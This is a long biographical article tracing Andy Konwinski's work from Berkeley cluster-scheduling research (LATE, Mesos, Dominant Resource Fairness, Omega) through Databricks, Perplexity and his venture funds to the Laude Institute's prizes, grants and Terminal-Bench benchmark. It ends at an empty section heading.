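# Andy Konwinski: From Berkeley's AMPLab to the Laude Institute

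## Research on shared computer clusters at Berkeley, 2007 to 2013

Andy Konwinski is a computer scientist who worked on the Mesos and Spark software projects as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and later co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. In June 2025 he committed $100 million to start the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds open AI research. In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, the letter announcing the institute, Konwinski (2025) traced the idea to his student years and the lesson he took from them, that "breakthrough ideas matter, but only if you ship them."

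When Konwinski arrived at Berkeley in 2007, large Internet companies already ran on clusters of cheap servers. A cluster is many machines joined by a network and used as one computer. Google processed about 20 petabytes of data a day on its clusters with a method called MapReduce. A MapReduce program splits its input into chunks, runs a small "map" task on each chunk, and then runs "reduce" tasks that combine the results. If a machine fails, the system reruns its tasks on other machines. Yahoo was the main developer of Hadoop, the open-source version of MapReduce, whose code anyone could read, use and change.

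Every cluster also needs a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machine, and when. Konwinski's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-agent Cluster Scheduling for Scalability and Flexibility* (2012), described the scheduler's basic purpose as pairing tasks with the resources they need to run. This is hard because clusters have thousands of machines of different ages and speeds, some of which are failing at any given time, and because the people sharing them want different things.

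### Slow tasks in Hadoop

In his first year, Konwinski worked with Matei Zaharia, a fellow doctoral student, on a weakness in Hadoop. A job ends only when its last task ends, so one slow machine can delay hundreds of others. To limit the delay, Hadoop started a second copy of a slow task on another machine and kept whichever copy finished first. It gave each task a progress score between 0 and 1, and treated a task as slow if it had run for at least a minute and its score was more than 0.2 below the average.

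In 2008, Zaharia, Konwinski and colleagues showed in *Improving MapReduce Performance in Heterogeneous Environments* that this rule could fail badly. Hadoop gave a reduce task a third of its score for copying data over the network, a third for sorting it and a third for processing it, although copying usually took the most time. Once 30% of the reduce tasks had finished, the average score was about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/3, or 53%. Tasks still copying had at most 33%, so the rule classed them all as slow. In runs on 900 machines rented from Amazon, Hadoop duplicated 80% of its reduce tasks, and the needless copying overloaded the network. The rule also missed some stuck tasks. The average could never exceed 100%, so a task that stalled at 95% could never fall far enough behind to get a second copy.

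Their replacement, LATE (Longest Approximate Time to End), ranked tasks by how long each still had to run:

- progress rate = progress score ÷ time the task has been running
- time left = (1 − progress score) ÷ progress rate

Suppose a normal task takes 60 seconds. Task A runs at a fifth of normal speed but is 90% done, so it has 30 seconds left. Task B runs at half speed and is only 10% done, so it has 108 seconds left. LATE copies B because B will delay the job, whereas a rule based only on speed would copy A. LATE also limits copies to 10% of the cluster's task slots, copies only tasks from the slowest quarter, and never places a copy on a machine from the slowest quarter.

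The estimate assumes that a task progresses at a constant rate, and Zaharia and colleagues described a case in which this assumption ranks two tasks in the wrong order. If every task slows down after its first half, a task that started later looks faster than one that started earlier, even though it will finish later. They kept the formula because Hadoop's reduce tasks tended to speed up after the copying phase.

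The gains varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | Average gain in speed over Hadoop's own rule | Average gain over making no copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, 243 virtual machines with uneven load | 27% | 31% |
| Sorting, 100 virtual machines, eight slowed on purpose | 58% | 220% |
| Text search, 204 virtual machines, eight slowed | 36% | 57% |
| Word count, 204 virtual machines, eight slowed | 8.5% | 179% |
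| Sorting, 15 virtual machines at Berkeley, uneven load | 162% | 104% |

Zaharia and colleagues summarised LATE's improvement on Amazon's machines as a factor of two. That is closer to the best run with slowed machines (93% faster) than to any of the Amazon averages. LATE still beat Hadoop's rule on average in every setting, and in the small Berkeley cluster Hadoop's rule was worse than making no copies.

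Konwinski wrote in his launch letter, "We shipped the work back into open source." Apache Hadoop's public log records this work in the entry *speculative execution start up condition based on completion time*. The entry began with a complaint from a user, Koji Noguchi, about four reduce tasks stuck at 95% because of a bad disk, a case the old rule could not catch. Konwinski took on the issue and posted eight versions of a fix. Two other developers, Devaraj Das and Amar Kamat, posted nine more, and the change went into Hadoop 0.21.0. In his replies to reviewers, Konwinski warned that the code now differed enough from the code used in the paper's experiments to need more testing. He also pointed out that if all tasks ran at the same speed, the "slowest quarter" would be an arbitrary quarter.

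So the published speed-ups don't strictly describe the software that users received. Users also found new problems in it. Apache Hadoop's later report *speculative execution is too aggressive under certain conditions* described a version that still made too many copies. Another developer on the project complained that a task that started well and then broke down could wait too long for a copy, because its good early progress kept its average high. Such problems are not unusual for software in real use.

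### Mesos and resource offers

LATE made one program run better on a cluster, but by 2009 many organisations wanted to run several different programs on the same machines. Hadoop was good at scanning large files. MPI, an older standard from scientific computing, was better for jobs whose parts constantly exchange messages, and researchers kept writing new systems for other kinds of work. Researchers call each of these systems a framework, meaning software that manages and runs jobs on a cluster.

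The usual way to share a cluster was to give each framework its own fixed block of machines. Hindman, Konwinski and colleagues (2011) illustrated the drawbacks in *Mesos* with the example of Facebook, whose 2,000-machine cluster could run only Hadoop jobs. An engineer there who wanted to write an advertising program with MPI would have needed a second cluster and a copy of terabytes of data, even if the first cluster had idle machines.

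One way out would have been a single scheduler that knew the needs of every framework. Hindman and colleagues rejected it. Such a scheduler would have to plan for millions of tasks at once and express the needs of frameworks that nobody had written yet, and it would replace the schedulers that existing frameworks already had. Mesos splits the decision into two levels instead. A central program, the master, settles how much each framework may have. The framework's own scheduler then picks what to accept and what to run on it. Their example goes as follows:

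1. A machine reports to the master that it has 4 processors and 4 GB of memory free.
2. The master applies the organisation's sharing policy and offers all of it to framework 1.
3. Framework 1's scheduler replies with two tasks, one needing 2 processors and 1 GB, the other 1 processor and 2 GB.
4. The master sends the tasks to the machine, which starts them. One processor and 1 GB remain, and the master can offer them to framework 2.

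A framework can refuse an offer and wait for a later one, so the master does not need information about why one machine suits a framework better than another. Hadoop, for instance, runs faster when a task is on the machine that stores its data. Hindman and colleagues found that waiting one to five seconds for the right machine was enough to place nearly all tasks on the machines that stored their data. A framework can also register a filter in advance, such as a list of the only machines it will accept, to avoid offers it would refuse.

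This way of sharing a cluster relied on tasks being short. At Facebook the median task took 23 seconds, so machines often became free, and a new framework entitled to 10% of the cluster could expect to wait about a tenth of the average task length to get its share. Long tasks could hold up machines, so Mesos could kill them after a grace period, but this was harmful to MPI jobs, whose tasks depend on one another. Mesos consisted of about 10,000 lines of code, and the Berkeley group ran it with 50,000 emulated machines.

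Benjamin Hindman led the project, according to Manning's *Preface* to a handbook on Mesos, and soon took it to Twitter, where it helped end the site's outages. Konwinski is the second of the paper's eight authors, which supports biographies that call him a co-creator of Mesos.

### Dividing processors and memory

Resource offers don't determine how much the master should offer to whom. With a single resource, the standard rule is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible. If two users each want more processors than there are, each gets half. With both processors and memory to share, it's no longer obvious what "half" means, since one user may need mostly memory and the other mostly processors.

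*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), on which Konwinski is the fourth of six authors, proposed comparing users by their dominant shares. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

Take a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB. User A's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 GB. One such task takes 1/9 of the processors but 4/18, or 2/9, of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. User B's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors. Starting with A, the allocation runs like this:

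| Next task goes to | Processors left | Memory left | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 9 | 18 GB | 0 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 14 GB | 2/9 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 13 GB | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| A | 4 | 9 GB | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 8 GB | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| A | 0 | 4 GB | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A runs three tasks and B runs two. Each gets two thirds of the resource it needs most, more than the half it would get if the cluster were split evenly.

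The more obvious rule is to add up each user's percentages and make the sums equal, but this can fail that last test. In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues' talk on the work, one of two users gets 43% of the processors and 43% of the memory, less than the user would get from half of the machines. An economist might instead give both users equal halves and let them trade. In the 9-processor example, trading uses the machines more fully, but it rewards lying. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, B's share of the processors rises from 55% to 60%. Under dominant resource fairness, users can't gain by making false claims.

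Lying by users was a practical worry. The talk described users at one company who had a low quota for map tasks and disguised map tasks as reduce tasks. It also described a search company that gave dedicated machines to anyone who kept them busy enough, where users ran empty loops to make the machines look busy.

*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes the rule as widely adopted in cluster computing and attributes this to these same properties. The documentation of Volcano, a current open-source scheduler for batch jobs, recommends the rule for AI training.

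### Omega, and what Mesos could not do

Konwinski next worked on cluster scheduling as an intern at Google. The company was looking for a design to replace its scheduler, a single program that had grown for years and become very hard to change. In *Omega* (2013), Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues tested Mesos as one candidate and found it unsuitable for Google's needs.

The problem with Mesos was that it offered a given resource to only one framework at a time, so no other framework could use the resource while that one was planning. The offer effectively locked the resource. Computer scientists call this pessimistic concurrency, because the system is designed on the assumption that schedulers will conflict and prevents it beforehand. Omega used optimistic concurrency instead. Each scheduler planned on its own copy of the whole cluster's state, then tried to write the result to the master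 copy. If two schedulers had claimed the same resources, one succeeded and the other refreshed its copy and tried again. Schedulers didn't have to wait for each other, but some of their planning was wasted.

Which design works better depends on the workload. In three Google clusters, more than 80% of jobs were batch jobs, which compute something and stop. But services such as web servers held 55% to 80% of the resources, and 20% to 40% of the service jobs ran for over a month. Placing a service so that one failure can't take down all of its parts could take Google's existing scheduler tens of seconds. Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated Mesos and Omega on such a mix. Omega placed every job. Under Mesos, the slow service scheduler held nearly all the free machines while it planned, so the batch scheduler kept retrying with the few that were left, and some jobs were still not placed after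 1,000 attempts.

Omega had limits too. In a more detailed simulation of one of Google's busiest clusters, once the service scheduler needed about 10 seconds per job, the average job hit at least one conflict and had to be planned again, and waiting times exceeded Google's 30-second target. Omega also had no central mechanism to enforce fair shares. Google could accept this because business priorities mattered more to it than fairness, but rival research groups sharing a university cluster might not accept it.

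The comparison was slightly unfair to Mesos because the version tested offered all free resources to one framework at a time. Smaller offers would have reduced the blocking, though less of the cluster would then have been visible to each framework. The Mesos team agreed that the limitation was real. Konwinski was second author of both the Mesos paper and the Omega paper, which described Mesos's shortcomings. In his dissertation, he presents the two systems as successive steps away from a single central scheduler. Konwinski lists test-of-time awards for both papers, Mesos in 2021 and Omega in 2023.

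### Spark, and Konwinski's part in it

Spark is the best known of these systems, and the one in which Konwinski had the smallest documented research role. It was developed alongside Mesos. Hindman and colleagues wanted to show that a framework built for one kind of work could outperform a general one. Their example was Spark, which ran on Mesos and was designed for programs that use the same data repeatedly.

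Such programs are common in machine learning. Fitting a statistical model can take dozens of passes over one dataset, each adjusting the model slightly, and Hadoop read the data from disk on every pass. Spark keeps the data in the cluster's memory between passes. Hindman and colleagues found that it ran repeated machine-learning work at up to ten times Hadoop's speed.

Data held in memory is lost when a machine crashes. Keeping copies on other machines protects the data but uses up memory and network capacity. Spark instead records the operations that produced each piece of a dataset, for example "read this part of the log, keep the lines that contain an error, extract the time". If a machine fails, Spark repeats those operations for the lost pieces only. This takes little computation when there are few operations to repeat, and programmers can save an intermediate result to disk when there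 are many.

Zaharia led the work on Spark and is the first author of both papers that introduced it, in 2010 and 2012. Konwinski is not an author of either. Biographies differ on his role in Spark. According to UW Alumni's *Andy Konwinski ’07*, a profile from his first university, he "cocreated" both Mesos and Spark. On his own website, Konwinski distinguishes between the two, writing that he "co-created" Mesos and "was part of the team that created Spark". Databricks makes the same distinction in its staff biography, *Andy Konwinski*, which calls him a co-creator of Mesos and a founding committer of Spark. A committer is allowed to change a project's code directly, and Apache's *Current Committers* for Spark includes him.

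Konwinski was part of the Spark team, and his clearest contribution was getting people to use the system. According to an early O'Reilly author biography, he developed and led the AMP Camp training events and the first Spark Summit. This work mattered a lot because Spark was a free system competing with an established one. It also resembled what he would later do at Databricks, which he and others from the project founded in 2013.

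### How the Berkeley labs worked

Much of Konwinski's student work predates the AMPLab (Algorithms, Machines and People), the Berkeley laboratory where his biographies place it. The AMPLab opened in 2011 and closed in 2016. The LATE paper dates from 2008, Mesos began in 2009, and the first Spark paper came out in 2010. The Mesos and fairness papers appeared in March 2011 but report research done mostly before the AMPLab existed. The earlier projects belonged to its predecessor, the Reliable Adaptive Distributed systems lab, or RAD Lab.

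The overlap was normal at Berkeley, where systems labs were planned to last about five years. A few professors from different fields agreed on a problem, shared one room with their students, built working software and then shut the lab down. Some of them then started the next lab with a new problem and new partners. David Patterson, who led several of these labs and now sits on the Laude Institute's board, argued for the fixed end date, saying it forces researchers to choose a new subject before the old one goes stale. The AMPLab combined machine learning, databases and computer systems, which helps explain why a systems group cared about programs that pass over the same data many times. The Laude Institute has since borrowed much of this model for the labs it funds.

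The research had both public and private funding. In the LATE paper, Zaharia and colleagues thanked two California state programmes, Canada's national science funder and thirteen companies that sponsored the RAD Lab, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. The AMPLab also received both kinds of funding, including a $10 million award from the US National Science Foundation in 2012, defence research money and support from many corporate sponsors.

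Besides money, the companies supplied machines, job records and code, which let graduate students find problems too large to find on a university's machines. After the LATE experiments exposed a bug in Amazon's network software, Amazon moved them to a separate test cluster, where the students eventually used about 800 virtual machines, nearly all that the hardware could hold. Facebook's job records shaped the design of Mesos and the tests of dominant resource fairness. Omega relied on Google's records and, for its most realistic tests, on Google's own scheduling code.

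## Databricks, Perplexity and investing in researchers, 2013 to 2024

In 2013, seven people from the Berkeley group founded Databricks to build a business on Spark, which anyone could use for free. The founders were Ali Ghodsi, Andy Konwinski, Ion Stoica, Arsalan Tavakoli, Patrick Wendell, Reynold Xin and Matei Zaharia. The same year, the Spark team gave the project to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that already oversaw Hadoop.

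### What Databricks sold and what stayed open

Spark was easy to download but took a lot of work to run. An organisation had to rent or buy machines, install Spark on all of them, connect it to the data, control who could see what, and repair whatever broke. Databricks took over this work. Its customers opened a web page, asked for a cluster of machines, and typed their programs into a notebook, a document that holds code next to its results. Databricks ran the machines through cloud providers, starting with Amazon, and charged for the computing customers used. Spark remained open source, but Databricks kept the code for its own service closed.

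The free project and the paid service helped each other. Revenue from the service paid engineers who wrote much of Spark's new code. The free version reached far more programmers than a young company's sales staff could have, and some worked for firms that would rather pay for the service than run their own clusters. Customers' large, messy workloads also exposed faults in the software, much as Facebook's job records had in Mesos.

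A weakness of the arrangement was that competitors could sell Spark too, and Amazon did, with its own hosted version. Databricks responded in part by not releasing some improvements as open source. One of these was Photon, a faster engine for running queries that Databricks built for its paying customers.

Databricks has also moved well beyond Spark. Stanciuc (2026), in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, reported that its annualised revenue had passed $7 billion. More than $1.5 billion of that came from data warehousing (databases for analysing a company's records), which was more than doubling each year. Spark gave Databricks its first users and its reputation, but the company added other products over the following decade, so its present value is a poor measure of what the open project alone was worth.

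### Konwinski's jobs at Databricks

Konwinski held three main jobs at Databricks. His staff biography lists them in order but without years, so the dates have to be inferred from events and products.

The first job was marketing, which for a free software project mostly meant bringing its users together. Konwinski created the Spark Summit, first held in December 2013 and now called the Data + AI Summit. It continued the work of the AMP Camp training events at Berkeley, but a company now paid for it.

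Konwinski then built the education department and the professional services department, whose staff work directly with customers to get the software running on their data. He describes building both "from scratch". With three others, he also co-wrote *Learning Spark*, a handbook that O'Reilly published in 2015, and he announced a series of five free online courses on Spark for Databricks. The courses and the book taught people to use software that they could run without paying Databricks. They also created a supply of trained Spark programmers, and a company is more likely to buy a service if it can hire people who know how to use it.

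Konwinski's last job at Databricks was in product management, as vice president for AI and machine learning. The main open-source project of this period was MLflow, which Databricks released in June 2018. Building a machine-learning model usually means training many versions with different settings and data, and a team can lose track of which version gave which result. MLflow records the code version, settings, scores and model file for each training run. It also packages the finished model in a standard format, so that another team can use it without rebuilding the original setup.

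Suppose a bank trains 40 versions of a fraud detector, and version 31 does best. Six months later, that version starts to miss fraud. With the records, the team can find the exact settings used to train version 31, retrain it on newer data and compare the two. Without them, someone has to reconstruct the work from memory and old files.

Databricks kept the basic MLflow software open source and sold a managed version, much as it had with Spark. Konwinski helped announce the managed version's public preview. He stepped back from daily work at Databricks in 2019 and began investing in young companies.

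### CS Grad Ventures and the meeting with Srinivas

Konwinski and Andrew Krioukov, who had also studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started a small venture fund called CS Grad Ventures. Large venture funds typically raise money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, but CS Grad Ventures raised it from computer science PhDs and professors and invested it in young companies founded by people like them.

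Konwinski explained in *Laude Ventures* in December 2024 that the fund's aim was to "democratize Venture Capital back to the researchers themselves." He added that the fund would have to find "the next Databricks" to succeed. That is realistic, because most young companies return little or nothing, so such funds need one very large success to pay for the rest.

The fund's limited partners were also its scouts. One of them, an AI researcher at Meta, introduced Konwinski to Aravind Srinivas, who had a Berkeley doctorate and had worked as a research scientist at OpenAI. They checked each other's reputations through people they both knew, including Srinivas's doctoral supervisor, who was teaching a Berkeley class on startups with Konwinski. Konwinski invested in Srinivas, and in August 2022 they founded Perplexity with Denis Yarats, who had come from Meta's AI research group, and Johnny Ho.

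Another limited partner, who also had a Berkeley PhD, became Perplexity's founding engineer. Konwinski does not name this person or the one who made the introduction. By his account, the fund supplied the introduction, some of the references and an early employee, in addition to money.

An investor with this kind of network can get information that is hard to get elsewhere. A new company has no sales to examine, but a supervisor or former colleague may have watched its founder work for years. But the people giving the references may also have money in the fund, or a student in the company. Researchers whom nobody in the network knows are also less likely to get an introduction. Konwinski describes looking for founders in "top CS programs", which narrows the search further.

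### What Perplexity does, and how open it is

Perplexity began as a search engine that answers questions in sentences instead of returning a page of links. It searches the web for pages relevant to the question and passes the useful parts to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use information newer than its training data. Readers can follow the citations to check the answer, though the answer may still misstate what is on a page.

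According to *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Perplexity does not train its own base models and sends different tasks to models from different suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing products. In February 2026 Perplexity added Perplexity Computer, an agent that carries out longer tasks on a computer. International Business Times' *Nvidia Could Double Down on Perplexity. AI Startup Seeks $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* (2026) put Perplexity's annualised revenue above $750 million in August, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year.

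Perplexity is open in a much weaker sense than Spark. Users can check its answers through citations, but they can't download the search service, change it or run it on their own machines. Spark users can leave Databricks and keep using the software, an option Perplexity users don't have. The company has published some model weights, including R1 1776, a modified version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but these are a side product. Perplexity grew as a closed service built largely on models that other companies had trained.

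Konwinski's role at Perplexity is thinly documented. He describes himself as one of the first investors, a co-founder and the president, and UW Alumni also calls him president, but neither explains what the president does. Huxiu reported that he had not joined full-time, while Srinivas was chief executive, Yarats ran the technology and Ho was responsible for ranking and back-end systems. The evidence therefore best supports describing him as an early backer who helped assemble the company. No record comparable to the Hadoop log or the Mesos paper links him to the design of its product.

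### Laude Ventures

In December 2024 Konwinski announced Laude Ventures, a larger successor to CS Grad Ventures. The name comes from "cum laude", the Latin phrase for graduating with honours. UW Alumni describe Laude Ventures as a $150 million seed fund, which invests at the very beginning of a company's life, for startups launched by academic researchers.

Konwinski and Krioukov brought in a third partner, Pete Sonsini, who had been an investor for 18 years and had backed the founders of Databricks and Perplexity. Sonsini came from NEA, a large venture firm that is still a Databricks investor. Neither Konwinski nor Krioukov had comparable experience running a large fund.

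The researchers from the first fund invested again, and Konwinski wrote that their number had doubled to more than 50. They included David Patterson and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A third of the group (about 17 in a group of 50) had founded a company worth at least $1 billion, and a fifth (about 10) had founded one worth at least $10 billion. These investors were an unusual group and not typical of computer scientists, and the phrase about democratising venture capital fits them less well than it fitted the first fund. The researchers' share of the $150 million is not public.

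Konwinski wanted the new fund to support "ten more companies" like Databricks and Perplexity. In one of its early deals, Laude Ventures led a $12 million investment in Arcade, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished. Arcade makes software infrastructure for AI agents. The fund is a for-profit business, separate from the nonprofit that Konwinski started six months later under the Laude name.

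### Where the $100 million comes from

SiliconANGLE's *Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, launches $100M research institute* (2025) described the institute's $100 million as Konwinski's "own cash". "Pledge", the word UW Alumni use, is more careful, since it means a promise to give and doesn't tell us how much has been paid. When TechCrunch took up the question of how Konwinski could afford it, the answer was the value of the two companies, then $62 billion for Databricks and $14 billion for Perplexity. Both have since risen:

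| | Valuation in June 2025 | Last completed funding round | Later talks | A 1% stake at the last completed round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databricks | $62 billion | $190 billion (August 2026) | about $225 billion (November 2026) | $1.9 billion |
| Perplexity | $14 billion | $20 billion (2025) | more than $30 billion (August 2026) | $200 million |

The figures from the talks are less reliable than the others. In *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*, Dina (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the negotiations were at an early stage and the terms could change. The higher Perplexity figure comes from The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*, which relied on unnamed people who knew of the discussions. In October, Pritchard (2026) found in *Perplexity Valuation 2026* that most of the valuations quoted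 for the company still came from a single funding round in 2025.

Konwinski's stake in either company is not public. Press estimates have counted him among AI's new billionaires since March 2025, but such estimates rely on guesses about his holdings. The 1% in the last column of the table is only a yardstick, and he may own more or less. A small holding would be enough to reach $100 million, which was about 0.16% of Databricks or 0.7% of Perplexity at June 2025 valuations. At Databricks' August 2026 valuation, it was about 0.05% of the company.

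Databricks is probably the larger source. In June 2025 it was worth more than four times as much as Perplexity, so Konwinski's percentage stake in Perplexity would have had to be more than four times his stake in Databricks for the two holdings to be equal in value. That is possible, because Perplexity was young and had fewer founders, but it would be a big difference.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Ghodsi, now Databricks' chief executive, has said that the company will go public, but not during the current volatility in AI. *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* (Dina, 2026) reports that Perplexity plans to list in 2028. Until a company lists, its founders can sell shares only when the company or its investors arrange it. Databricks planned to use part of the money from its $62 billion round to let current and former employees sell shares. It is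 not public whether Konwinski sold any, or how the pledge is split between his Databricks and Perplexity fortunes.

### What Konwinski took from the two companies

In the Laude Ventures announcement, Konwinski credits the network of research founders with helping Perplexity. He also sees something of the Databricks and Perplexity founders in many of the PhDs and professors he has since taught and advised. He concludes that researchers can change the world "through open source and through startups", and that he should help more of them do it.

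Much of the work that turned Spark from a lab project into a widely used product was teaching, organising events and helping early customers. Academic research grants rarely pay for that. Konwinski spent years doing this work at Databricks, and it may also have taught him that promising research needs practical help as well as money, though this is inferred from the jobs he held.

Neither company's success proves that the approach works in general. Mesos came from the same group, was also open source, and had a company, Mesosphere, behind it, but it lost most of its market to Kubernetes, a rival open-source system from Google. CS Grad Ventures found Perplexity, but Konwinski doesn't say in his account how many other companies the fund backed or how they did. Srinivas had a Berkeley doctorate and a job at OpenAI, and might well have found investors without the fund.

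Databricks grew from a project that its founders gave away, and Perplexity from a closed product, so the two successes don't show whether researchers' work should be open. They are a good argument for investing in researchers, because both companies had founders with research training who knew one another or knew the same people.

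## Starting the Laude Institute and choosing what it funds, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Konwinski and David Patterson began writing a paper about how computer scientists could influence AI's effects on society. Seven others joined them, and by December the paper had become a plan for funding research. Konwinski then set up the Laude Institute to carry out parts of the plan.

### A plan for prizes and temporary labs

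Jeff Dean and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped write *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). The group interviewed about two dozen experts, including Barack Obama, the Nobel laureate John Jumper and the novelist Neal Stephenson, and drew five guidelines from the conversations. Four advised developers to build AI that works with people, automate drudgery first, allow for differences between rich and poor countries, and run rigorous trials wherever a mistake could hurt someone. The other was to aim AI at fields where jobs would grow as they had in programming. The United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, although each could do far more, because cheaper software created so much new demand. Farming also became more productive, but demand for food barely grew and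 most of the jobs disappeared.

The interviews produced no new data, and the group picked its own experts, so the guidelines amount to informed opinion. The funding proposals were more concrete. Cuéllar and colleagues set 18 milestones, such as an AI assistant for scientists and a workable procedure for auditing AI systems, and wanted a prize of at least $1 million for each. They worked out one prize in detail, for a training course of three to six months that raises the yearly income of workers earning $30,000 or less by at least $15,000. At least half of those who started would have to finish, half of those who finished would have to get the raise, and at least 100 people would have to succeed.

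They listed 18 earlier prizes as evidence that prizes work. Twelve had paid out in full, after a median of three years. But they chose the examples themselves, and a payout shows that someone met the target, not that the prize was the reason.

Where a topic had too little research behind it, they proposed centres lasting three to five years, like Patterson's labs at Berkeley. A centre could help define success for a related prize. To keep the research open and transparent, they wanted to bar the organisation that was awarded the centre from winning that prize, and to judge the centre by how well it helped others compete. They hoped to work with government, but the money was to come from technologists who had prospered in computing, and they gave as an example the Laude Institute, which did not exist yet.

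### The Konwinski Prize

The same month, at the AI conference NeurIPS, Konwinski offered $1 million of his own money for an AI system that could fix more than 90% of a set of real software bugs. He based the contest on the benchmark SWE-bench, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks come from GitHub, where programmers share code, and each gives the AI a bug report and the faulty program to fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of hidden tests that check the result. Tests in the first set fail on the faulty program and check whether the bug is fixed, while tests in the second already pass and check whether the fix broke anything else. A fix counts only if every test passes.

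SWE-bench's bugs and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In *Why I built the Konwinski Prize*, Konwinski (2024) said he would prevent this by collecting the test problems after entries closed. He allowed only open-source code and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He recalled that the Netflix Prize, another $1 million contest, had inspired Zaharia to create Spark. In *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the best entry would get at least $50,000 even if it missed the 90% mark, and that the leading score on SWE-bench was then 55%.

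The first round drew 616 teams. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the $50,000 prize with a score of 7.5%. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* wrongly presented this as the score of "top AI models". The rules excluded closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the entries ran on the machines of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Contamination, weaker models and harder bugs may each explain part of the drop from 55%. The result also dates from July 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

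In March 2025, Konwinski promised another phase of the K Prize in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025). By July 2026 he had posted nothing more about the prize on his website, although the Laude Institute still listed the $1 million offer on its home page in June 2026. The offer seems to stand, but no second result appears to have followed.

### The launch in June 2025

Konwinski launched the institute on 23 June 2025 with Chris Rytting, K. Tighe, Justin Fiedler and Lindsey Gregory as co-founders. All four had worked on the prize, as had Alex Shaw, who joined as a founding member of the technical staff. Patterson chairs the board. Its other members at the launch were Joelle Pineau, a former head of AI research at Meta, and Dean.

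Konwinski started the institute to help more researchers act on the lesson he learned as a student, that ideas matter "only if you ship them". The institute is a nonprofit that operates through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Konwinski said this structure lets the institute move fast and pay well enough to compete for staff. He did not say who owns the corporation. His $100 million was to get the institute started, with more money from other technologists.

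The institute's first large grant went to Konwinski's old department, for a new AI Systems Lab at Berkeley whose leaders include Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia. Press reports at the launch put the grant at $3 million a year for five years and said the lab was due to open in 2027. Stoica and Zaharia are obvious people to run it, given what Berkeley's earlier labs produced, but they also founded Databricks with Konwinski and advise the institute.

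### Slingshots and Terminal-Bench

Slingshots are quick grants for research already under way. Besides money, a team may get computing power, help from Laude's engineers or advice on turning a prototype into a product. Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025) set only one condition, that recipients release their work as an open-source project, a startup or something else people could use. The institute's *Announcing Slingshots // TWO* (2026) narrowed the condition to open source.

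The three batches up to June 2026 contain 42 projects. Most are tools for building, running or testing AI systems, similar to the work Konwinski knew from Berkeley. One exception, described in the Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // THREE* (2026), is a chip that handles tiny amounts of fluid to measure how proteins interact.

Of the 42 projects Laude has funded, 15 include at least one of the research advisors Konwinski named at the launch, and five of those include Zaharia. The share has fallen from 7 of 15 projects in the first batch to 5 of 14 in the second and 3 of 13 in the third. Advisors don't necessarily help choose the grants, and some overlap was likely because Laude recruited them from among the leading people in these fields.

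Laude's showpiece is Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can do jobs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The jobs include compiling a program, training a model or repairing a badly configured system. Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026):

- a written instruction
- a container, which is an isolated software environment where the agent can work without affecting anything else
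- tests that check whether the job is done
- a reference solution, which proves that the task is possible

An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), a version of GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks on part of the benchmark, for a score of 58%.

Konwinski says Terminal-Bench went "from idea to industry-standard benchmark in 126 days". It came out in May 2025, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it at the release of Claude 4. The description "industry-standard" has held up, though it was bold for a benchmark only a month old. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* also calls Terminal-Bench the standard test for agents that work in a terminal.

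Terminal-Bench is better evidence of what Laude's own people can do with a good university partner than of what a grant does for an outside team. Shaw, a Laude employee, led the project with Mike Merrill of Stanford, and Konwinski advised it. Counting back 126 days from May puts the start in January 2025, months before the institute opened.

Snorkel AI (2026), a company that helps fund Terminal-Bench, reported that version 2.1 of the benchmark corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% in May 2026 and Claude 5 Fable reached 83.1% in June, a gap well within the margin of error. The choice of agent, the program around the model, made a larger difference. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own agent and 78.2% with the benchmark's standard one.

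Newer models have come out since, as has a harder version of the test, Terminal-Bench 3.0, which is the current one. More than 100 people contributed to it or reviewed it. Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0* records that it was called Frontier-Bench for a time, until the community voted to return to the Terminal-Bench name.

### Moonshots

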